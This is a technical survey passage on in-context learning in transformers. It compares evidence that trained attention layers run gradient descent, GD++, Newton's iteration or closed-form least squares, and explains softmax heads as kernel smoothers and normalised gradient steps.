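The preconditioner is also fixed, and this causes a worse failure. For a long test prompt, the layer of Zhang and colleagues predicts approximately x_qᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w, where Λ is the covariance of the training inputs and Λ′ that of the test inputs. If the two are equal, they cancel and the prediction is correct. If we multiply every test input by a constant c, then Λ′ = c²Λ and the prediction is c² times the right answer.

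Least squares doesn't have this problem, because it inverts a matrix computed from the prompt's own inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that the larger softmax transformers of Garg and colleagues also failed when the inputs were rescaled. The fact that those models matched least squares on familiar data therefore didn't show that they were running the same algorithm. Changing only the query doesn't harm the linear layer if the prompt is long, because the prediction is linear in the query.

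Training on more varied inputs did not fix the failure in a theoretical analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which gave each prompt its own variances, drawn independently for each direction from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow again converges to a global minimum, but the layer has to use the same preconditioner for every prompt. In the limit of long prompts, the best compromise is to multiply by ⅓ in every direction. On average the prediction is then a third of the correct value, and a third of the squared error remains however many pairs the prompt contains. This error is due to the architecture, since no other weights would do better.

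Changing the functions matters much less than changing the inputs. If Zhang and colleagues' layer receives labels from a non-linear function, it approaches the best linear predictor as the training and test prompts get longer. Mahankali and colleagues also consider non-linear functions in training. They assume that the inputs are standard Gaussian and that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the labels leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. Random neural networks with Gaussian weights in the first and last layers satisfy the condition on functions. Under these assumptions, the layer that minimises the outer loss still takes one gradient step on linear least squares, and only the step size may change. For example, if the label is the squared length of the input times a random sign, no linear function of the query helps, so the best step size is zero and the layer always predicts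 zero.

To see whether larger models are equally brittle, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression. Some were trained only on inputs with equal variance in every direction, and others on inputs with random variances. The first group still predicted well on random variances of ordinary size, but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. The second group did better, but was still less accurate than least squares at nine times. In both groups, error also spiked on prompts longer than those in training, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to position codes that training had never updated. The larger models must therefore adapt to the inputs in the prompt to some extent, which a single linear layer with a fixed preconditioner can't do.

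## Which algorithm several trained layers run

Stacking K copies of the hand-set layer gives K steps of gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues trained stacks of linear attention on the same regression prompts, the models generally did better than K steps of gradient descent, even when its step size was tuned. The trained stacks therefore compute something other than plain gradient descent. This is consistent with the theorem of Mahankali and colleagues, which proves the gradient step optimal only for a single layer. The main candidates for what the stacks compute are a version of gradient descent that also changes the inputs, Newton's method, and, in one very small model, the exact least-squares formula.

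### Gradient descent on changing inputs

The simplest stack is a looped model, which applies one layer repeatedly with the same weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one that applies its layer twice. Early in training, its implicit model resembled the result of two gradient steps. By the end, its loss was lower than gradient descent's and the resemblance had weakened.

They explained the gain by a change in the inputs. The hand-set layer alters only the labels, but a layer can also alter the inputs:

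xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

The columns of X are the context inputs, and γ is a number stored in the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this extra update GD++. A single attention head can make both changes, because its value can contain both the input and the prediction error, and the projection can multiply the input part by −γ. The query's input goes through the same update, so it remains comparable with the context inputs.

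To see why this helps, write S for XXᵀ, the sum of all xᵢxᵢᵀ (this time without dividing by N). Each eigenvalue λ of S measures how much the inputs vary along one direction. A gradient step of size η on the undivided loss multiplies the error of W along that direction by 1 − ηλ. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, and the directions with small eigenvalues take the longest to learn. The input update replaces λ with

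λ(1 − γλ)²

which hardly changes small eigenvalues but can shrink large ones considerably.

For prompts with 25 pairs, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues from 0.097 to 7.712 across 10,000 prompts, and the looped model they trained on such prompts had γ = 0.099. This γ changes the smallest eigenvalue to 0.095 and the largest to 0.43. The new maximum is 1.50, reached by eigenvalues that were near 3.4. The ratio of largest to smallest therefore falls from about 80 to 16, and the next gradient step could be five times as long without overshooting.

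The last layer computes the prediction from the inputs it receives, so its own update to those inputs does not affect the prediction. GD++ and plain gradient descent are therefore equivalent in a single-layer model.

GD++ with tuned η and γ had the same loss as the two-step looped model and nearly the same implicit W. Averaging the trained weights with hand-set GD++ weights also worked, as it had for one layer. A layer looped ten times gave similar results.

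Von Oswald and colleagues then trained five layers with separate weights. To match them, GD++ needed its own η and γ in every layer, which makes ten fitted numbers, though the last γ has no effect. The match was again almost perfect, and the loss was close to zero. This five-layer model did better than the layer looped ten times, so varying η and γ between layers seems to help more than adding steps.

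Averaging the weights failed at five layers, except with some random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that a change of scale in one layer can cancel a change in another, which their correction for scale doesn't handle. Even if they are right, the five-layer claim rests on similar behaviour, without the direct comparison of weights that supports the single-layer claim.

### Newton's iteration

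Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, propose a different algorithm. Least squares needs the inverse of S, and Newton's iteration approximates it by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

After each iteration, M Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the current estimate of the regression weights. If M is already the inverse of S, the update leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the remaining error is I − MS, and multiplying out the update shows that each iteration squares it:

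I − (2M − MSM)S = (I − MS)²

Suppose S has an eigenvalue of 0.1. Each step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 leaves 90% of the error along the corresponding eigenvector. If Newton's iteration starts from M = I, its error along that eigenvector starts at 0.9, and each step squares it.

| Steps | Error left by gradient descent | Error left by Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
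| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9³² ≈ 0.03 |

Fu and colleagues start from M = αS instead, where α is a small number. This makes the first error 1 − αλ². With α = 1, this error is 0.99 in the example, and Newton's iteration needs eight or nine steps to reduce it to 0.03.

The number of gradient steps needed to reach an error of ε generally grows in proportion to κ log(1/ε), where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Newton's iteration is a second-order method, meaning that it corrects for the curvature of the loss, and the number of steps it needs grows only as log κ + log log(1/ε).

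### Matching layers to iterations

Fu and colleagues used a more realistic model than von Oswald and colleagues did. It had the GPT-2 architecture, with softmax attention, MLPs, a causal mask, 12 layers and eight heads per layer. They trained it on 20-dimensional regression using Garg and colleagues' method.

To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the model and retrained only the final readout, once for each layer. The predictions improved with depth. This is weak evidence for an iterative algorithm, because most deep networks compute more useful features in later layers, and a new readout can use them. Not every network improves this way, though. In an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, the predictions did not improve from layer to layer.

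The more informative test compares speeds. The model makes a prediction after every context pair, so each prompt yields a list of errors. For each layer, Fu and colleagues found the number of Newton iterations whose errors had the highest cosine similarity with the layer's errors. They did the same for gradient descent, then repeated the comparison using the implicit weights instead of the errors.

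From the third layer to the ninth, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The last few layers essentially computed least squares, so there was little left to improve. Gradient descent could reach errors similar to those of the later layers, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

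Gradient descent should converge most slowly when the eigenvalues are very unequal. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with input variances of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. They chose the directions at random for every prompt, so a preconditioner stored in the weights couldn't correct for the unequal variances. The trained transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, roughly what its last layers had matched on the easier data. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do as well.

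They also tried conjugate gradient, which chooses each step based on the earlier ones, and found that it converged more slowly than the transformer. Among all methods that start from zero and multiply by S once per step, conjugate gradient reaches the lowest inner loss after any given number of steps. The result therefore also rules out gradient descent with momentum or with a different step size at every step. If the layers converge faster than conjugate gradient, each layer must do the equivalent of more than one multiplication by S.

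This evidence does not single out Newton's iteration, because BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, matched the layers just as steadily. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method.

They also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but this construction differs from the model they trained. It assumes attention without a causal mask and with a different non-linear function in place of softmax, and it performs one iteration per layer, while the trained layers seemed to perform three. Some of the extra iterations may take little computation. While M is small, MSM is negligible and each iteration roughly doubles M, so a layer could imitate three early iterations just by multiplying M by eight. That wouldn't work in the later iterations, when the error is already small.

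### How GD++ can be a second-order method

The two accounts are closer than they sound. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ with well-chosen parameters also needs only about log κ + log log(1/ε) layers.

The speed comes from making the eigenvalues of S nearly equal. Suppose they start between 0.1 and 1, and every layer sets γ to one third of the reciprocal of the current largest eigenvalue. Over four layers, the ratio of largest to smallest falls from 10 to 4.8, 2.4, 1.46 and then 1.09. The ratio roughly halves at first. Once the eigenvalues are nearly equal, each layer roughly squares the relative gap between them, much as Newton's iteration squares its error. A single gradient step in the fifth layer can then fit every direction at once, leaving at most 4% of the error. For the slowest direction in the table,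 Newton's iteration leaves 3% and gradient descent leaves 59%.

The two algorithms also differ in the powers of S they produce. Five steps of plain gradient descent produce powers up to the fifth. In GD++, the inputs also contain powers of S, and each layer multiplies three of these quantities together, so five layers reach the 121st power. Plain gradient descent does not use this capacity because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

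Fu and colleagues cite the theorem as support for their own account, and it removes most of the conflict. The evidence against plain gradient descent is strong in both sets of experiments. But we can't choose between GD++ and Newton's iteration by showing that a model converges quickly, since both algorithms do. The theorem also allows the parameters to be chosen to suit the eigenvalues of a particular problem, whereas a trained model must use the same γ for every prompt.

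### Noise that varies between prompts

Training does not always find GD++, even for linear attention. Vladymyrov and colleagues added noise to the labels, with a new noise level for every prompt. The best ridge penalty equals the noise variance σ², so a good model has to estimate σ² from the prompt. For long prompts with standard Gaussian inputs, ridge regression amounts to multiplying the least-squares weights by N/(N + σ²). With N = 20, this factor is 1 for clean labels and 0.8 for σ² = 5.

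GD++ cannot adjust this factor to the noise. In the experiments it behaved like ridge regression with one compromise noise level for all prompts, and it did poorly. Fully trained linear transformers did much better, and matched or beat many of the baselines built from ridge regression.

The trained weight matrices were mostly diagonal, and models restricted to diagonal matrices performed equally well. When the input dimensions are interchangeable, four numbers specify a layer with diagonal matrices.

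| What the number controls | Effect | Used in GD++ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs changing inputs | Evens out the eigenvalues | Yes |
| Inputs changing labels | Takes the gradient step | Yes |
| Labels changing inputs | Carries information from earlier gradients forward | No |
| Labels changing labels | Rescales all labels by an amount that depends on Σᵢ yᵢ² | No |

The last of these lets the model adjust to noise, because noisier labels have a larger sum of squares. A negative coefficient shrinks the prediction more for noisier prompts, as ridge regression would. In later layers the stored labels are residuals, so their size should indicate the noise even more accurately. The effect of labels on inputs resembles momentum, in which each step of gradient descent also includes part of the previous steps.

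These results make it hard to say that linear transformers run a single algorithm. The architecture allows a family of updates, and the training data determine which of them are useful. Two of the four numbers were enough to reproduce the trained model when the labels were noiseless, but not when the noise was uneven.

### A formula in place of an iteration

All these algorithms approach the least-squares solution through repeated multiplication and addition, because those are the only operations linear attention provides. Layer normalisation, which made von Oswald and colleagues' regression models perform worse, adds a form of division by dividing each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries.

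Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses this to compute least squares directly, building on an idea of Akyürek and colleagues. The task has only one input variable and a constant term, and the formula for the prediction at a query u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the context inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. The difficulty is the division by V.

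In Hagiwara's construction, the first layer subtracts the averages. The second layer gives each token a correction of the form (V, s, −s, −V), where s is proportional to C and very small. The standard deviation of these four entries is almost exactly V/√2, so normalising them divides s by V, up to a constant factor. If V = 2 and s = 0.003, for example, the standard deviation is 1.414 and s becomes 0.0021. The output weights then scale the result back to a normal size. This requires some very large weights and others close to zero.

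Hagiwara trained a model of the same size, with two layers, two heads and four entries per token, on prompts of 50 noisy pairs. If the model divides by V in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should vary with 1/V from prompt to prompt. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in two of ten training runs. It was only 0.51 in the most accurate run, so that model probably used another method.

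The construction is only approximate, because the averages include the query's token. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) removes this problem with a mask that excludes the query from the sums. Errors fell by roughly a factor of ten in most runs. The correlation again exceeded 0.9 in only two of ten runs, but one of those two was the most accurate of the ten.

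Hagiwara also regressed the model's output in that run on the formula's terms and several others. The formula's terms had coefficients of almost exactly 1 or −1, and the rest were close to zero. But the training target was the least-squares prediction itself, so an accurate model would give these coefficients whatever method it used. The correlation with 1/V is better evidence about the method.

A comparison with gradient descent shows the same problem. Four gradient steps with a tuned step size gave a mean squared error of 0.000061, and the trained model gave 0.000058. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few to run four steps, and that a larger model might use gradient descent after all.

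The experiments also used an ℓ₁ penalty, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero and makes a compact solution easier to recognise. The first paper applied it to the input and output weights, and the second only to the output weights. Hagiwara reports similar results without the penalty for the unmasked model, but leaves removing it from the masked model to future work. A larger limitation is that the task has only one input variable, so least squares requires dividing by a single number. With several variables it requires inverting a matrix, which a single normalisation can't do. These papers show that training can, at least occasionally, find something like a closed-form solution in a model small enough to favour such a solution.

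### Looped models and iterative solvers

An iterative solver should be easiest to recognise in looped models, because they have to repeat the same operation. The looped models of von Oswald and colleagues are still the clearest case, since both their behaviour and their weights agreed with GD++.

Most other results on looped transformers concern what they could compute. *NLAFormer* (2025) proves that one preparatory layer followed by one looped layer can run conjugate gradient. According to Fu and colleagues, Giannou and colleagues had already constructed a looped transformer that runs Newton's iteration, using 13 layers per iteration. These constructions show that a looped transformer could implement almost any of the candidates, so we can't tell from the architecture alone which one to expect.

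Looping also removes some of the advantage of the best GD++ schedule. In the example with eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1, γ has to more than double at every layer because the eigenvalues keep shrinking, but a looped layer has to use the same γ on every pass. This fits the finding that ten passes through one layer did worse than five separate layers.

### Fitted after the fact

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed GD++, a non-standard method with extra parameters to tune, only after plain gradient descent had failed to match their deeper models. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that, with enough freedom to choose the formula and its parameters, some variant of gradient descent would match almost any model that solves linear regression.

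GD++ describes five layers with ten numbers, which is half of the 20 that matter on Vladymyrov and colleagues' count of four per layer. For ten-dimensional inputs, the matrix products of five single-head layers have 1,210 entries, but most of those have no use when the input dimensions are interchangeable, so comparing ten with 1,210 overstates the case for GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues also prove that the output of any linear transformer, trained or not, is linear in the query, and that with diagonal matrices its updates contain a least-squares gradient. Some resemblance to gradient descent was therefore guaranteed. The GD++ claim could fail only if the other two numbers per layer mattered, and with uneven noise they did.

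The values of γ provide a better defence. Von Oswald and colleagues calculated from the data alone which γ would make the eigenvalues most equal, then read γ off the weights of trained two-step looped models. For prompts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 pairs, the trained γ was 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029, slightly below the calculated values. If γ merely absorbed errors in the fit, we would not expect it to follow this pattern. There is no comparable check for the five-layer model.

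Tests on unfamiliar data also support GD++, though less strongly for deeper models. Von Oswald and colleagues repeated their one-layer tests and also drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The looped models still behaved almost exactly like GD++, but the deeper models with separate layers matched it less well far from the training range. For models with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues also limited all token values in both the transformer and gradient descent to between −10 and 10. When both reach this limit, their losses level off, so agreement there is weak evidence that they run the same algorithm.

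So far, the evidence for GD++ comes mainly from linear attention and the evidence for Newton's iteration from a softmax transformer with MLPs, so each algorithm could correctly describe the model it was tested on. A better test would compare the candidates on the same trained model.

One could start with prompts that have chosen eigenvalues, measure how much error the implicit W retains along each direction, and compare the result with the curve predicted for each algorithm. Newton's iteration leaves an error of (1 − αλ²) raised to an even power, so after the first iteration it does not overshoot along any direction. Gradient descent and GD++ can overshoot, which would show up as an error with the opposite sign. An exact least-squares solver would leave no error at any eigenvalue.

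Rescaling the inputs would test the constants. Fu and colleagues compute α from each prompt, so rescaling does not affect their Newton's iteration. The models of Garg and colleagues, trained in the same way as Fu and colleagues' transformer, fail when the inputs are rescaled. If such a model runs Newton's iteration, it probably stores α in its weights and should fail once αλ² exceeds 2.

GD++ subtracts a prediction from the context labels at every layer, while the construction of Fu and colleagues leaves them unchanged until M is finished. Probes could look for this difference to test which algorithm a trained model runs, but only if the model keeps the labels in a form that a probe can read.

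## Softmax attention as a regression solver

A softmax head exactly solves two optimisation problems, whatever its weight matrices contain. In each, it fully minimises a simple loss, without a linear model or a step size. It does not compute the gradient step of linear attention. Softmax attention performs gradient steps only under further conditions, such as a second head with opposite scores, a very long prompt or an exponential loss.

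### The output as a weighted least-squares fit

Let αⱼ = exp(kⱼ·q/√d) be the weight of token j before normalisation, and look for the single vector o that minimises

Σⱼ αⱼ ‖vⱼ − o‖²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Σⱼ αⱼ (vⱼ − o) = 0 and

o = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ

This is the head's output. There is no other minimum, because every αⱼ is positive. Statisticians call the formula the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after two 1964 papers, and it is the basic kernel smoother.

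A kernel smoother normally measures similarity by distance, but attention compares vectors by dot product. Wang and colleagues relate the two through the identity

−‖k − q‖² = 2 k·q − ‖k‖² − ‖q‖²

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every token, so it cancels when the softmax normalises the weights. The term ‖k‖² doesn't cancel, so ordinary attention gives long keys more weight than a Gaussian kernel would at the same distance from the query. If the layer first scales all keys and queries to length one, ‖k‖² is also the same for every token and the head becomes a Gaussian kernel smoother. Some large models include this scaling because it makes training more stable.

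*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses the same identity and notes that the kernel's bandwidth, the width of the neighbourhood it averages over, is the square root of the softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores). *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) gives a construction that produces an exact Gaussian kernel without the scaling, by first passing the inputs through a non-linear map whose dot products reproduce the squared distances.

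*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training a single softmax unit on regression prompts reduces to choosing the bandwidth of a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. If every function in training is constant, the best bandwidth is infinite, so the head averages all the noisy labels equally. Functions that change quickly need a smaller bandwidth. Linear attention has no such adjustment, because multiplying its scores by a constant leaves the relative weights unchanged. For example, doubling scores of 1 and 3 changes the softmax weights from 0.12 and 0.88 to 0.02 and 0.98, while the linear weights keep their ratio of one to three.

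A narrow window also helps when the data change partway through a sequence. Wang and colleagues tested several layers, with no trained weights, on an artificial sequence of 256 vectors whose rule changed after the first quarter. Each layer had to predict the next vector at every step. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the keys from before the change were unlike the new ones and received little weight. The error of a least-squares layer that weighted all pairs equally stayed high, and linear attention did worst.

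### The weights as a trade-off with entropy

The attention weights solve a problem of their own. Write sⱼ for the scores (already divided by √d) and τ for the temperature, which is 1 in standard attention. Among all sets of positive weights p that sum to one, softmax minimises

F(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ sⱼ + τ Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

which is the negative average score plus the temperature times the negative entropy. Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, give a short proof. Let πⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ)/Z be the softmax weights, where Z is the sum that normalises them. Taking logarithms gives sⱼ = τ log πⱼ + τ log Z. If we substitute this into F and use the fact that the weights sum to one, we get

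F(p) = −τ log Z + τ Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/πⱼ)

Only the last sum depends on p. It is the relative entropy between p and π, which is never negative and is zero only when p = π. Softmax is therefore the unique minimiser. (The minimum value, −τ log Z, is also the energy that some attention layers lower when they update the token vectors.)

With scores of 1 and 3 and τ = 1, putting all the weight on the higher score gives F = −3, and equal weights give −2.69. The softmax weights of 0.12 and 0.88 give −3.13.

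Bethencourt de León and Holm also study a hypothetical kind of attention whose weights change gradually to reduce F, and prove that for fixed token vectors the weights always converge to softmax. An ordinary head computes the softmax weights directly from the formula, and it also computes the solution to the output's least-squares problem directly. Because it takes no intermediate steps towards either minimum, the fact that it minimises these two objectives doesn't support the claim that a transformer runs an iterative optimiser.

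### Predictions outside the range of the labels

In the running example, the pairs are ((1, 0), 2) and ((1, 1), 3), and the query is (1, 2). A softmax head with scores of 1 and 3 predicts 2.88. It can't reach 4, the exact linear fit's prediction, because its output is a weighted average of the labels 2 and 3.

The output projection can multiply the average by a constant, but the result still isn't a linear function of the query. A factor of 1.39 would correct the prediction for this query. For the query (0, 0), however, both scores are zero, so the head would return 1.39 times the average label, or 3.47, whereas every linear map gives 0.

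### A gradient step from two heads

Two heads can get much closer to a linear function if their scores have opposite signs. Suppose one head multiplies every score by a small number γ, and the other multiplies it by −γ. When γ is small, the weights of the positive head are approximately

(1/N)(1 + γ(sⱼ − s̄))

where s̄ is the average score. The negative head has the same weights with a minus sign before γ. Subtracting its output from that of the positive head removes the plain average of the labels and leaves

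(2γ/N) Σⱼ yⱼ (sⱼ − s̄)

This is 2γ times the covariance between labels and scores. The approximation is better than it looks, because the terms in γ² are the same in both heads and also cancel. If the scores are xⱼ·x_q and the output projection multiplies the difference by η/(2γ), the prediction becomes

(η/N) Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)·x_q

which is one gradient step from W = 0 on data whose inputs have had their average, x̄, subtracted.

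In the example the average score is 2, so with η = 1 the limiting prediction is ½(2·(−1) + 3·1) = 0.5. Two softmax heads give 0.38 with γ = 1 and 0.498 with γ = 0.1. The plain gradient step, which doesn't subtract the average, gives 5.5. Both inputs have 1 as their first entry, and the subtraction removes it, so the 2 in the correct map W = (2, 1) has no effect on the heads' predictions. In general, the limiting prediction differs from the plain gradient step's by η times the average label times x̄·x_q, which is usually small when there are many pairs with inputs centred on zero.

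In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) extend this to whole layers. They show how 2H softmax heads can approximate any linear attention layer with H heads, provided the token vectors average roughly to zero.

### What trained softmax heads learn

He et al. also trained such models from random weights, using one layer of softmax attention and prompts of 40 noisy pairs with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs. After training, two numbers described almost everything a head did. One, ω, multiplied the scores xⱼ·x_q, and the other, μ, multiplied the resulting weighted average of the labels, so every head was a kernel smoother.

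With two heads, one had ω = 0.13 and μ = 3.5, and the other had ω = −0.13 and μ = −3.5. This arrangement produces a gradient step. With four heads, training found essentially the same predictor. One head had both numbers close to zero, two negative heads together acted as one, and the fourth was positive. A single-head model can't subtract one head's output from another's. It learned ω = 0.52 and μ = 1.42, and its error was higher.

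The step size agrees with theory too. The two-head model has an effective η of 2·0.127·3.50 = 0.887, while He and colleagues' formula,

η = 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/N)

gives 0.879 for a noise variance σ² of 0.1. They derive the formula from an approximation to the outer loss. If we average the squared error over prompts, as we did for linear attention, we get the same formula exactly for a step on centred inputs, so the approximation does no harm here.

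The form of the loss also explains why the heads come in opposite pairs. If the values of μ don't sum to zero, the prediction includes a multiple of the average label, which is mostly noise when the inputs are centred on zero. Equal and opposite values of ω then cancel the other even powers of the scores. The remaining unwanted terms get smaller as ω shrinks and μ grows to compensate. The weights did move this way late in training, but the loss hardly changes as they do, so where they stop depends on details such as the learning rate.

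He and colleagues prove that, among models with heads of both signs and equal ω, the approximate loss is lowest in the limit as ω goes to zero. They acknowledge that they have not proved this for the true outer loss, so their evidence that training finds the centred step comes mainly from experiments, supported by a theorem about a simplified problem.

He and colleagues also tested which part of softmax matters by replacing the exponential with 1 + tanh(x), a straight line or a squared straight line, while keeping the normalisation. The heads again formed opposite pairs, with effective step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01, although the separate values of ω and μ varied. The slope of the function near zero therefore seems to matter more than its shape. When the inputs were correlated, the two heads kept their opposite signs and also learned a preconditioner.

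They also report that softmax models trained on 40 pairs kept improving on prompts of up to 100 pairs, while linear attention got worse beyond 40. This advantage comes from the normalisation. Their linear layer had the factor 1/40 built into its weights, so its predictions grew with the length of the prompt. The earlier calculation for linear attention divided by the actual number of pairs, and its error kept falling.

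Two softmax heads are not always enough to reproduce an update. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) trains attention layers to reproduce one from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Linear attention can compute this update exactly. So can two heads that set negative scores to zero, because the positive part of x minus the positive part of −x is x. In the experiments, two such heads matched the target after a slow start, while softmax attention stopped improving early with either one or two heads. The paper attributes this to softmax needing more heads to approximate the update. The construction by He and colleagues also needs the token vectors to average to zero, which is true of Gaussian regression inputs but may not be true of other data.

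### Very long prompts

A single softmax head can also behave linearly, even when its scores are not small, if the prompt is long and the inputs are Gaussian. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. Inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution have a density proportional to exp(−x²/2), and softmax multiplies this by exp(ax), where a depends on the query. Since

exp(−x²/2) exp(ax) = exp(a²/2) exp(−(x − a)²/2)

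the weighted inputs again follow a Gaussian, now centred on a. Their average is a, so the output is proportional to the query even though every individual weight is exponential. With more dimensions and covariance Λ, the average moves by Λa. For labels yⱼ = w·xⱼ, a head with a = A x_q then predicts wᵀΛA x_q, just as normalised linear attention does. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this fact to extend a theorem from linear to softmax attention.

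The result seems to contradict the earlier limit on a single head, whose output can't leave the range of the labels. But an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs has labels of every size, so there is no range to leave. With a finite prompt the range matters again. To produce an average of a, the head relies on the few inputs that happen to lie near a, and these become rare as a grows. In importance sampling, a statistical method that reweights samples in the same way, N samples with weights exp(a·x) are worth roughly N exp(−‖a‖²) equally weighted ones. For the models of He and colleagues, with a typical query, this gives:

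| | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the scores, ω | 0.52 | 0.13 and −0.13 |
| Multiplier of the average label, μ | 1.42 | 3.5 and −3.5 |
| Fraction of the correct answer predicted on an unlimited prompt | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Equally weighted pairs that the 40 are worth to each head | 10 | 37 |

The single head could lower ω and use more of its data, but it would then have to raise μ to keep the slope, which would amplify the noise in the average label. A second head can subtract that average, which lets the model keep ω small. Both models approach a linear function as the prompt grows, so they differ mainly in how much data they waste.

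*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* proves bounds for finite prompts. The squared difference between a softmax layer and its infinite-prompt version shrinks at least as fast as an inverse power of the prompt length, up to a logarithmic factor, with a smaller exponent when tokens vary more. The paper also bounds the difference throughout training, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem that linear attention learns a preconditioned gradient step extends to softmax attention when prompts are long enough. Unlike He and colleagues' analysis, this training result fully covers inputs with any covariance.

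The tokens must be independent draws from one distribution, and the limit is linear only because that distribution is Gaussian. If the inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability and the labels are w·x, attention over an infinitely long prompt outputs w·tanh(a), which levels off at the largest label. Words in a text are neither independent nor Gaussian, so a long prompt alone is no reason to expect linear behaviour from a language model.

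### Gradient descent on a function

So far the aim has been to recover a step on a linear model, which treats the exponential as a nuisance. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, put the non-linearity to use. They let the implicit model be any function f that we can build from a kernel k. A gradient step on the squared loss then changes the whole function:

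f ← f − η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) k(xᵢ, ·)

After one step from f = 0, the prediction for the query is η Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_q). This is attention with k(xᵢ, x_q) as the weight of label i. Here the attention layer supplies the kernel, whereas the earlier construction for non-linear functions used an MLP. Each further layer takes another step by subtracting the current prediction from each stored label, as before.

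Cheng and colleagues give a simple setting of the weights that carries out these steps. They prove that the steps converge to the best possible predictor if the non-linearity in the attention matches the distribution of the data, as it does when the data come from random functions whose values at any two inputs have covariance k. They also offer theoretical and experimental evidence that training finds this setting.

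The match is exact for attention that uses exp(xᵢ·x_q) without normalising it. Softmax also divides by a sum that differs between queries, which amounts to using a separate step size at each input. The method still works in the running example when each layer uses softmax weights and subtracts its predictions from the stored labels. The first layer predicts 2.88 as before and leaves residuals of −0.5 and 0.27. A second layer smooths these residuals and raises the prediction to 3.06, and a third raises it to 3.19. Depth therefore lets softmax attention predict values outside the range of the labels, even with one head per layer. As more layers are added, the prediction approaches 3.65 rather than 4, because the function they converge to fits both pairs but is not linear.

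### Logistic regression with an exponential loss

For yes-or-no labels there is a loss whose gradient already contains a softmax. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, code the labels as 1 and −1 and put the product zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ in each context token. One more token holds a weight vector θ, the current guess at the classifier. A pair is on the correct side when θ·zᵢ is positive, and the inner loss is

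L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ)

Strictly, this is the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss for pairs that are safely on the correct side. Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

−∇L(θ)/L(θ) = Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ)

The right-hand side is the output of a softmax head with −θ as its query and zᵢ as both keys and values. Adding a multiple of it to θ is a step of normalised gradient descent, though that name more often refers to dividing the gradient by its length. The match is exact with one head, for any number of pairs and layers, and does not require small scores or long prompts.

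If θ = (2, 0) and the two context tokens hold (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are −2 and 0, so the weights are again 0.12 and 0.88. The larger weight goes to the pair that θ does not yet classify correctly. Stacking layers moves θ towards the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap.

Besides this construction, Zhang and Cao prove a theorem about training. A single layer starts from zero weights and is trained on Gaussian inputs to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent. It converges instead to normalised gradient descent, on inputs rescaled by a factor close to one. They suggest that transformers may therefore discover algorithms different from the one they are trained to imitate.

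A more mundane explanation is that a softmax head always divides by the sum of its weights, so this layer could not have learned the ordinary step exactly. Learning it would also have brought little benefit in high dimensions, because the loss at a random θ of length one is nearly the same for every prompt. This loss is close to exp(σ²/2), where σ² is now the variance of the inputs, and the trained layer multiplies its output by almost exactly this factor times the teacher's step size. The two algorithms therefore take nearly the same step on the training data.

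They differ more when the layer is applied repeatedly, because ordinary gradient steps get shorter as θ improves and the loss falls. Zhang and Cao prove that looping the trained layer L times recovers the direction of the true classifier with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/L + d/N. This holds with high probability for a broad class of input distributions, including some unlike those in training. The setting is narrow because the prompt must include a token for θ, and the training target is that vector instead of the query's label.

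## Softmax attention as descent on an energy

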